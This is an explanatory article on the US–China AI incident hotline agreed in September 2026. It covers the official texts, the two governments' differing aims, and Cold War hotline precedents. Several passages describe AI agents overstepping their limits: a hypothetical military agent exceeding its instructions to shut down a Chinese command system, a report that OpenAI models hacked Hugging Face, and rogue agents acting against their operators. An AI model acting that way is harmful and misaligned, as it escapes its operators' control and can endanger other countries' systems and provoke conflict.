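# The US–China AI hotline: what was agreed in September 2026 and who would answer the call

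## What the two governments agreed between May and November 2026

The US–China AI hotline is a planned line for the two governments to warn each other of dangerous events involving artificial intelligence. They announced it on 25 and 26 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. As of early December, no source reports that it is working, and neither government has publicly named the office that would staff it, the kinds of event it would cover or the day it would open.

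The September agreement also set up the AI Dialogue, a recurring series of talks in which officials exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. The hotline is separate from these scheduled talks and would be used between them, when something has gone wrong and one government needs to tell the other quickly.

### Hotlines, incidents and "super intelligence"

A hotline is a communication line between governments that both sides keep ready for urgent messages in a crisis. The equipment matters less than having someone on duty at each end who can trust that a message is genuine and pass it to a person who can act on it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people had likened the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That link began in 1963 as a teleprinter line. The two governments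 call the new channel a "bilateral communication channel", and "incident channel" is a convenient short name for it.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. It could include a software agent breaking into a foreign computer network against its operators' wishes, a false AI-generated intelligence report that leads armed forces to go after the wrong target, or a failure in a power grid that an AI system helps run. The two governments have published no shared definition, so outsiders cannot tell which of these would count.

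The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or "SI", as its name for AI of every kind, whereas researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean an AI far more capable than any human. Trump prefers the new term because, he says, the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", as IANS reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the "era of super intelligence" announced the executive order he signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". An "SI incident" in a US government document is therefore any AI incident, and may involve an ordinary system. A headline such as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) could easily mislead readers about this.

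### From Beijing in May to New York in September

Trump paid a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by a US president in nine years. He and Xi discussed AI there and agreed to start talks on it between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Opinions of that promise differed from the start. In an account dated 25 May, Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with helping to bring AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue between the two countries, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, put the question to a group of specialists in its *Forum*. The introduction described the promise of the newly announced channels as "uncertain".

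The first rough date emerged two months later, on 21 July, when Reuters reported, citing several sources, that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's planned visit to Washington on the 24th. Asia Times (2026) named the risks of frontier models (the most capable AI systems of the day) and the protection of intellectual property, but not a hotline, as the subjects it expected to top the leaders' own agenda.

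The talks took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation. This was the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, so AI shared the agenda with tariffs. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the two sides had agreed to hold further talks about a hotline for notifying each other of AI incidents that raised national security concerns.

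That was a modest result. Kahn (2026), in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*, wrote two days later that it was unclear what the announcement meant in practice, and asked who would answer the call. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, described the outcome of the same meeting as a US proposal, and reported that the Chinese government had not yet said whether it would accept and that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the talks. The two accounts are compatible, because a delegation can agree to keep discussing an idea without accepting it.

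Chinese reports from that week fit this reading. Xinhua, the state news agency, headlined its account *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 24 September the commerce ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, said at a press conference that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" and that the teams had reached several points of consensus in New York. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), published by Global Times, listed mostly trade subjects: tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an arrangement made earlier in Kuala Lumpur. The report mentioned AI as a topic the teams had discussed but did not mention a hotline.

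US and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden, so the spokesperson's "first" is true only with the words that follow it. In New York, the two sides took up AI for the first time within a trade negotiation, which the US Treasury and a Chinese vice premier were running. The commerce ministry promised to stay in close contact with the US side on follow-up work through the same mechanism.

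### The two September texts

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Until late on the last day, the visit seemed to have produced nothing formal on AI. That afternoon, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, still believed the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, they treated the incident line as a plan that US officials had announced before the leaders met.

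Their post was out of date within hours. At 11:29 that night, Washington time, the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit, which has three sentences on the AI Dialogue and the incident channel. About six hours later, Xinhua published the Chinese confirmation, a short bulletin headed *Urgent* (2026). Within the hour, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is item seven of the eight, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

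The two passages appear one after the other in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which makes them easy to compare.

| | White House, 25 September | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
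| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Who staffs the channel | Nothing | Nothing |
| What must be reported | Nothing | Nothing |
| When the channel opens | Nothing | Nothing |

The passages each have three sentences in the same order, and the sentence on the incident channel is nearly identical in both. Officials probably agreed on one wording, which each government then adjusted for its own use. The Chinese government confirmed the US announcement of the channel in almost the same terms, which it had not done after the New York meeting.

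The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term "SI", and CBS News repeated the claim in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout, and its list does not mention an agreement about names. Either Xi accepted the term for American use only, or the White House overstated what he had accepted. The difference has no practical effect for now, since both governments mean the same technology. The two terms would cover different events only if US officials began to read "SI" in the researchers' sense and limited the channel to the most advanced systems.

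The American deadline, "by November", would have allowed a meeting in October, but the Chinese one, "in November", would not. The larger uncertainty is what would count as an "exchange". IANS, drawing on the South Korean agency Yonhap, said the phrase appeared to refer to the meeting that Trump and Xi were expected to hold in Shenzhen in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, instead described an "AI-specific dialogue" scheduled for that month, which sounds like a separate session. A conversation between the two presidents would be enough under the first reading, but the second would require officials to meet separately.

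Both governments also referred to the "next" exchange, which implies that one had already happened. It was most likely the New York talks, which fit the commerce ministry's description of a first dialogue. The phrase explains why the same talks seem to begin several times in the coverage. Trump and Xi agreed to launch them in May, officials held a first round on 20 September, and the White House announced five days later that the two countries had "established" them.

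Neither government specified who would receive a message or how serious an incident would have to be before it told the other side. Berkowitz pointed out that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each would give the other. The AI Dialogue has a month set, but the incident channel has no date. Each of the two texts is one government's summary of what the leaders agreed, not a treaty, and no joint document is public that could settle a disagreement about what was agreed.

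Below its eight numbered items, the Chinese ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a separate memorandum of understanding on "crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible. This memorandum is about crises between the armed forces in general, and the ministry did not link it to AI. An accident with an AI-guided weapon might plausibly fall under either the memorandum or the AI agreement, and neither government has explained which one its officials would use.

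The Associated Press judged that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts it spoke to thought the small steps worthwhile. One of them, Wang Zichen of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized", so that it would rest on more than the two leaders' personal relations. That is a fair account of the incident channel's aim, though the two governments still had to build the institution itself.

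### Talks, a decision and a working line

On 20 September the two sides agreed to talk about a hotline, and on 25 and 26 September their governments announced a decision to set one up. A working line would still need equipment, people on duty and agreed rules for using it. Reports on the hotline tend to blur these stages. Kahn's headline about an agreement to talk was accurate on 22 September but out of date four days later. ChinaTechNews announced the "creation" of a channel in the style of the nuclear hotline when the governments had only agreed to create one.

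The few later reports describe the channel as still in preparation. Bessent spoke on 10 November at a New York gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said that the two countries planned to establish a channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents. He also described the AI Dialogue in more detail than the September texts had, saying it would cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them and how to maintain human oversight. Two days later the same outlet wrote that the governments were "developing" the channel and planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing models.

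EconoTimes is a minor outlet and was paraphrasing, so its choice of verb is weak evidence. But both of its reports describe the channel as unfinished about seven weeks after the decision to build it, and no better source contradicts them. The Russian state outlet Sputnik ran Bessent's remarks under the headline *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The talks had already begun several times, so the word "launch" is poor evidence that officials had just met.

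### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but also unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. The US Commerce Department had tightened the controls three days before the meeting.

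Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for what the Chinese government calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". According to Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to step up contact and coordination, prevent risks from AI and make sure that it always remains under human control. In that statement, he did not announce an agreement or mention the incident channel.

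The American account goes further. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. The fullest report is a Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent's statements leave the scope of the commitment unclear. He spoke first of human involvement in "any military decisions", then of a bar on autonomous AI in "major military actions", and later of no "major military operation" starting without a human being involved. The broadest version would cover a single drone choosing a single target, while the narrowest might apply only to the order that begins a campaign. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with either, but it did not mention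 the armed forces, so the military commitment rests for now on Bessent's description.

Even the broad version of such a commitment would not replace a hotline, because it limits what each country lets its own weapons and planning systems do. The incident channel covers what one government tells the other after an incident, including accidents at private companies unconnected to the armed forces.

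BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) made a stronger claim about Shenzhen, reporting that the presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. The phrase does not occur in the Reuters report of Bessent's interview, and Xi's statement on AI contains nothing so specific. The site's trade coverage also gives reason for caution, because it reported an agreement to maintain the tariff truce, but Reuters wrote two days later that the truce's fate still appeared to depend on the leaders' next meeting. "Minimum guardrails" may be a loose summary of the language about human control. Without confirmation from either government or a major news agency, the reported agreement should not count as an outcome of the meeting.

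It is unknown whether the AI Dialogue met separately in November. No source gives a date, place or list of participants for such a session, and none reports that it did not take place. The September promise was kept, though only minimally, if a conversation between the presidents was enough. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a specific definition. If the promise meant a working session of officials, there is no public evidence that it was kept.

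Bessent had proposed the hotline to the Chinese side in September and was still promoting it on 10 November. Ten days later, he described what the trip had achieved, but the Reuters report of his remarks did not mention a channel that had opened or was about to open. This makes it less likely that the channel was ready by then, because an open line to Beijing would have been an obvious success to claim. The evidence is weak, though, since a reporter may leave things out and governments sometimes test a link quietly before they announce it.

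Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the final tariff cuts and the future of the truce appeared to be left for that meeting. The report did not mention the incident channel.

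## What Washington and Beijing each want from the channel

The two governments published almost the same sentence about the incident channel, but they want it for different reasons. The Trump administration wants early warning of accidents while American companies keep developing AI as fast as they can. The Chinese government presents its talks with the United States as part of a wider system of AI governance, in which it wants the United Nations to play the main role.

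### Bessent's case for a warning line

Bessent's gala speech of 10 November is the fullest American account of the channel's purpose. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes the text the Treasury released. Bessent wanted the AI Dialogue to guard against risks that both countries face, prevent misunderstanding, and let either country alert the other promptly and directly to serious incidents involving its models. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, he expected the talks on model testing and human oversight to be an exchange of best methods, including ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology".

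Better testing could keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, whereas a warning helps only after something has gone wrong. American engineers could share their methods for testing whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon, without letting Chinese engineers use that model or see how it scored. The line about human judgment is only a principle so far, because Bessent attached no procedure to it.

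He did not commit to limiting how fast the technology advances, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*. He told the audience that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and would have to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

Bessent described the dangers he had in mind in an early October interview with the news site Axios. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reported that he and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed rogue AI agents, which are programs that act against their operators' wishes, and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. The warning system would help both governments act before a problem spread. This is the strongest part of the American case, because a runaway agent or a terrorist group with a capable model threatens both countries,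 and either government would give up little of its competitive position by warning the other.

According to Stan, the United States still planned to "propose" the system, although the two governments had announced it a week earlier. US officials had probably not yet given China a detailed design.

### Why Bessent puts the American lead first

In early September, less than two weeks before he raised the hotline in New York, Bessent told an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news outlet, that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away from the United States on AI. He added that there would be "no day after tomorrow", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). One might expect someone who believes this to tell China as little as possible.

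Bessent credits the US lead in AI for making the talks possible. In a June speech to the Economic Club of New York, he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A Chinese account of the speech, Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), reported that he ranked this risk above worries about safety or lost jobs, and that he thought China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. In May, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he had said he did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the talks "and then roll those out to the world".

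On this view, slowing down would be a mistake even for someone who cares mainly about safety, because it would give up the advantage that makes Beijing willing to talk. The argument assumes that China is talking only because it is behind, but Chinese officials give other reasons. If the assumption is right, China's interest in the channel should fade as its models catch up, and Bessent told Axios that they can be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones.

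Bessent complained in the same remark that the Chinese models come without guardrails, the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. This suggests a better reason for wanting the line. If he is right, the United States has much to gain from hearing about Chinese accidents, and will have more to gain as the models improve. China has the same interest in hearing about American accidents. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026.

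### Trump's objection to AI rules

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was the American guardrail. He seems to have meant that the government should punish harmful uses of AI under existing law rather than write new rules for its development.

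In November he repeated his opposition at the summit in Shenzhen, but reporters heard one important word differently, as either "robust" or "globalist". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which used reports from the White House press pool, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, says he opposed "globalist" regulation. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also uses "robust", while Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) follows the "globalist" reading.

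If Trump said "globalist", he was repeating what he had told the UN, and his objection left the US Congress free to regulate. If he said "robust", he was opposing strong rules from anyone. The incident channel fits both versions because it doesn't regulate companies or give an international body any power. The difference would matter more if the two governments tried to build on the channel, for example by agreeing that companies must run certain tests before releasing a model.

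He does accept that AI needs some management. In the same Shenzhen speech he said it was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that required great care. In a CBS interview earlier in November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. He therefore judges any measure by whether it would slow American companies more than Chinese ones, and a line for sending warnings clearly would not.

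### Xi on human control

Chinese leaders speak more favourably of rules. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI for good and to keep its development "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Xi, unlike Trump, is somewhat open to setting boundaries. Xi had gone further in July, calling for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

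When Chinese officials speak of human control, they do not mean slower development. In September the foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow work on frontier models, arguing that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other governments in the region to use AI to upgrade their industries. He wants the technology to spread quickly, under rules that many countries share.

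China's case is strongest on who should write those rules. AI will affect every country, but a few American and Chinese companies build the leading models. If those companies and their governments set the rules alone, other countries will have to live with limits they had no part in choosing, some of which may serve to keep competitors out. Poorer countries hold a majority of seats in the UN, which is why Chinese officials call it the "main channel" for AI governance.

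In July, China also launched its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says China pitches it to developing countries as a way to share AI and avoid domination by a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as a criticism of US export controls on chips, or of a safety regime that would favor a few leading models over open-source ones, which anyone can download and adapt.

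### How Beijing explains a two-country channel

The incident channel fits this program badly. It has only two members, deals only with accidents, gives poorer countries no access to AI, and sets no ethical or technical standard, so it looks much more like something the United States would design.

On 28 September, two days after the Chinese foreign ministry published the agreement, a foreign reporter asked the ministry whether China was changing its position and whether a two-country arrangement could serve as a framework for the whole world. According to the question, which Sputnik's Chinese service printed at length, China had long favored a broad approach involving many countries, including ethical guidelines and procedures to keep AI under human control. The United States preferred a limited approach that dealt only with AI safety and with warnings between particular parties. The reporter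 said the new arrangement seemed closer to the American approach.

The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that China had always held that the UN should be the main channel and that the global system should be fair and equitable. He added that China was also willing to keep talking with the United States through the AI Dialogue, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He called such talks an integral part of a stable relationship between the two countries and an important path towards "AI for good and for all", in the wording of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

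His answer treats the two-country talks as an addition to the UN's work, which is reasonable. Governments often deal directly with a neighbor on a matter that is also before the UN. China's new organization has only 29 members, so Beijing was already working in smaller groups alongside the UN. And if Chinese and American models are the most likely sources of a serious accident, those two governments most need a direct line.

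But Guo avoided the harder half of the question, which was why the arrangement looked American and whether China had changed its approach. Xinhua reported only the part about whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global governance, and left out the suggestion that China had moved towards the American model. Guo also did not explain how a warning between Washington and Beijing would benefit other countries. A runaway AI agent could damage computer networks in Pakistan as easily as in China, and neither government has promised to pass warnings on.

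China may also value the talks because they give it standing. In May Guo had said that China and the United States, as two major AI powers, should work together to promote the development and governance of AI. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 28, 2026* (2026), he described Xi's whole visit with the same phrase he used for the AI talks, a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". That wording presents the two countries as equals, whereas Bessent says China is negotiating because it is behind. Both men can give their own account at home without disturbing the agreement.

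### Do the public and private positions conflict?

Roytburg wrote on 24 September that the Trump administration's "public posture and private diplomacy don't fully line up". At the UN, Trump had just denounced global control of AI, yet his treasury secretary was proposing a formal channel with China, which Trump treats as the main rival.

A warning line does not require either country to slow down, so the two can keep competing while they use it. The day before Roytburg's article appeared, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a broader proposal to the UN Security Council. He wanted countries to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check compliance, and then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have announced only an alert system, and only for themselves. As they have described it so far, it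 neither limits what they can do, as a ban would, nor lets outsiders check, as inspections would.

The diplomacy also soon became public. The White House published the agreement the day after Roytburg's article, and Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun at Trump's direction. The charge of inconsistency is therefore wrong on the question of slowing down.

On 26 September, the day the Chinese government confirmed the channel, Trump told reporters that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is hard to reconcile with this remark, because it would reveal a little of what American companies know. Stan also reported that Trump did not want an AI safety deal with China, although his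 government had just announced what most people would call one. He may have meant a deal that restrains the United States. If so, he and Bessent agree about the hotline but perhaps not about the testing exchange.

Trump and Bessent also differed on how serious the danger is. Trump compared predictions of an AI catastrophe to other "hoaxes", while Bessent was discussing rogue agents and biological attacks with a Chinese vice premier. By November Trump sounded closer to Bessent. In Shenzhen he spoke of managing the technology's bad elements, and he called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting as reported by EconoTimes. His position could easily shift again, and an official deciding whether to warn Beijing would want to know his current view.

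China can be criticized on similar grounds. Xi speaks of human control and shared rules, but his government rejects calls to slow down and made its first concrete AI safety agreement of the year with Washington, outside the UN. In his post before the summit, Trump claimed that leaving AI as it is was "China's position also". That was partly true, since neither government wants to slow development, but Xi has asked for common rules and standards and Trump has refused them.

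The same reply works for Beijing as for Washington, since a government can keep AI under human control without accepting a limit on how fast it develops AI, and can talk to one country without giving up on the UN. Xi's phrase about human control is also easy to agree with. Roytburg pointed out that speakers at the Security Council had used nearly the same words a day earlier, and that the phrase let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. The phrase is weak evidence of what China would do if human control required holding back a useful model.

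### Where the aims overlap and where they part

Both governments want to avoid a misunderstanding over AI. Neither will accept a slowdown to avoid one, but their shared aim is enough to support a line that carries warnings. Xinhua's report on Bessent's November speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), included his remarks about shared risks and misunderstandings but not his warning about illusions, the testing exchange or the alert line. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said at the same dinner that cooperation "may not resolve every challenge" but that "none can be resolved without it".

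Washington and Beijing disagree about what should come with the channel. Bessent said that the two presidents wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", and he spent much of his speech on the balance of trade. The Chinese formula also ends in "reciprocity", but it begins with "respect" and "fairness", and Chinese officials do not think US chip controls are fair. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened these controls to stop companies in several other countries from giving Chinese firms remote access to advanced chips. Washington saw this as a separate matter of keeping its lead. Beijing has reason to see it as part of the same relationship, and so as a reason to be less helpful elsewhere.

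The disagreement about rules would probably appear first in the exchange of testing methods. Bessent's remark in May suggests he sees such an exchange as a way to spread American practice, whereas Xi has called for standards that countries set together. Engineers could still compare methods without settling this. To agree on a common test that every advanced model must pass, the two governments would have to decide who writes it, whether other countries have a say, and whether a company must withhold a model that fails. Trump has already rejected rules that would control AI, and China would want the UN involved.

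## The case for a hotline: keeping an AI accident from being taken for an attack

Bessent said one purpose of the talks was to prevent misunderstanding. People who want a hotline are usually thinking of misattribution, in which an AI system does something its operators never intended and the other country takes it for a deliberate attack.

### From a malfunction to a reprisal

Suppose the US military uses an AI agent to probe foreign computer networks, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and starts shutting down part of a Chinese command system. Chinese officers see the system fail, but they don't know what the agent was told to do, or that the Americans have just noticed and are alarmed. They have to guess quickly whether someone in Washington ordered the shutdown, because if a war is starting, they may soon lose the means to respond. If an American official they can identify tells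 them that nobody ordered it and that engineers are stopping it, they have a reason to wait.

The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters report from 17 September, gives an American and a Chinese version of this argument. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, pointed out that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by an intruder. The country affected might struggle to tell any of these from an action the other government had ordered.

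Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University described a case in which every system works as designed. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. Jiang proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, which a government could use to explain that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

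"Still under investigation" may be the most useful of those messages. Operators will rarely know in the first minutes why a complex system misbehaved, and an official who waits for a full explanation will call too late. The official can report that nobody ordered the operation after checking only with the people who could have ordered it.

AI also makes it harder to tell an accident from an attack than it is with older weapons. A missile that veers into an empty field looks like a failure, but an AI agent that has misunderstood its task can keep choosing targets and trying new routes when blocked, which looks deliberate to the people defending the network.

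A hotline call will not stop two programs that are attacking each other within seconds. Jiang warned that such automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. But a call can affect what people decide next, such as whether to respond to a damaged network with missiles, which could start a war.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the channel should be judged as a confidence-building measure. Such measures are voluntary steps, weaker than arms control, that make rivals more transparent to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. The September agreement fits this description. This seems the right standard, because a channel that made either country less likely to mistake an AI accident for an attack would be a success even if the two trusted each other no more than before.

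China accepted the premise in a 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes as listing "strategic miscalculation" among the dangers. The argument for a hotline still depends on someone answering the call and believing the caller. Both are open to doubt, because China has left earlier US calls unanswered and a real attacker would also claim an accident.

### The line between Washington and Moscow

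Supporters of a hotline rely heavily on the example of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, says they avoided war through "some combination of deft handling and dumb luck". He considers the two governments' inability to communicate effectively in moments of great danger a glaring deficiency.

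On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a conciliatory letter that took nearly twelve hours to arrive in full. Before Kennedy had answered it, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with a harder demand. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he had the news read out on the radio because the diplomatic route was too slow.

The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, had to give his telegrams to a Western Union messenger. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) quotes Dobrynin recalling that the embassy could only pray the man would not "stop to chat on the way with some girl".

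The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, and the Direct Communications Link opened at the end of August. It ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The American teleprinter stood in the Pentagon, though The World's *The White House to Kremlin Hotline* notes that the line is popularly imagined on the president's desk.

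Text had advantages over speech. Each government wrote in its own language, so translators at the other end could work from the exact words, and leaders had time to think before replying. Operators tested the link every hour, day and night, often with passages from literature, so someone was on duty and knew the machine worked when a real message came in.

Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the link in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast and killed 34 of its crew. American carriers sent aircraft towards the scene. Egypt had already accused the United States of fighting on Israel's side, and Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet. Soviet commanders could easily have taken the planes as a sign that the United States was entering the war.

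President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. This use of the link is very close to what supporters want from an AI hotline. The Soviets could see the planes but didn't know why they had been sent, and a quick message from a sender they recognized told them.

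Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. In December 1979 President Carter used the link to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, answered that the Afghan government had asked for help, and Soviet troops stayed for nine years. Neither side had misunderstood the other, so a fast message had no mistake to correct.

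### How much the history proves

Ruhl admits that the effect of hotlines is hard to assess. Most crisis messages are classified, and nobody can know what would have happened without the line. Historians can show that Johnson's message arrived and that Kosygin acted on it, but not that Soviet forces would have done something rash without it.

Governments can misuse a hotline or send threats over it, as Kosygin did, but Miller considers it "an insurance policy worth having" because it costs little and could be essential in a crisis that is getting out of control. Other pairs of nuclear powers have set up their own hotlines, which shows that governments see some value in them. Their existence is weak evidence that they work, since a government might keep such a cheap line even if it had never helped.

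Communication scholars Taylor and Bean raise a different doubt. In *Close Calls*, they found that the institutions behind nuclear hotlines hold several competing ideas of what "communication" over them means, and that scholars had not examined these ideas critically. The 1967 messages support their finding, since the same link carried an explanation, bargaining over a ceasefire and a threat within a week. An AI channel could also end up carrying all three, and an official who expects threats will read an explanation with more suspicion.

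One proposed remedy is to limit the channel to factual, technical information about incidents. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US research group, recommend this in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, and say officials should settle accusations and exchange intelligence elsewhere. Such a rule would have barred Kosygin's threat, though no rule could stop a leader who wanted to send one.

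The Cold War model still has political appeal. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure line to Beijing modelled on the one to Moscow. She did so in October, less than two weeks after the two governments announced their own hotline. Her plan also included enforceable safety standards and independent testing of advanced models, neither of which the Trump administration has agreed to with China.

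### A lost drone and a strange machine

In an article published on the legal and security site Lawfare in June 2024, shortly after the Geneva talks, Ruhl describes two scenarios in which an AI hotline would be useful. In the first, the US military has thousands of autonomous systems in service, and one malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea. The Americans may want to tell the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, that the machine's behavior is unintended.

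This scenario suits the argument well because the Americans own the drone and would probably notice that it had stopped responding, so they could report the problem before it did much harm. They could also share facts that the Chinese side could check, such as the drone's last position and whether it carried weapons. Their message would be easier to believe if they added that they would not object to China shooting the drone down.

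The two militaries already have a direct line, the Defense Telephone Link, but according to Elmgren and Koh, a call on it requires 48 hours' notice. A stray drone could cause a clash long before then. Ruhl would accept either a new line or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. The second option is easier, but it would do little to prevent such a clash unless the two militaries also dropped the notice period.

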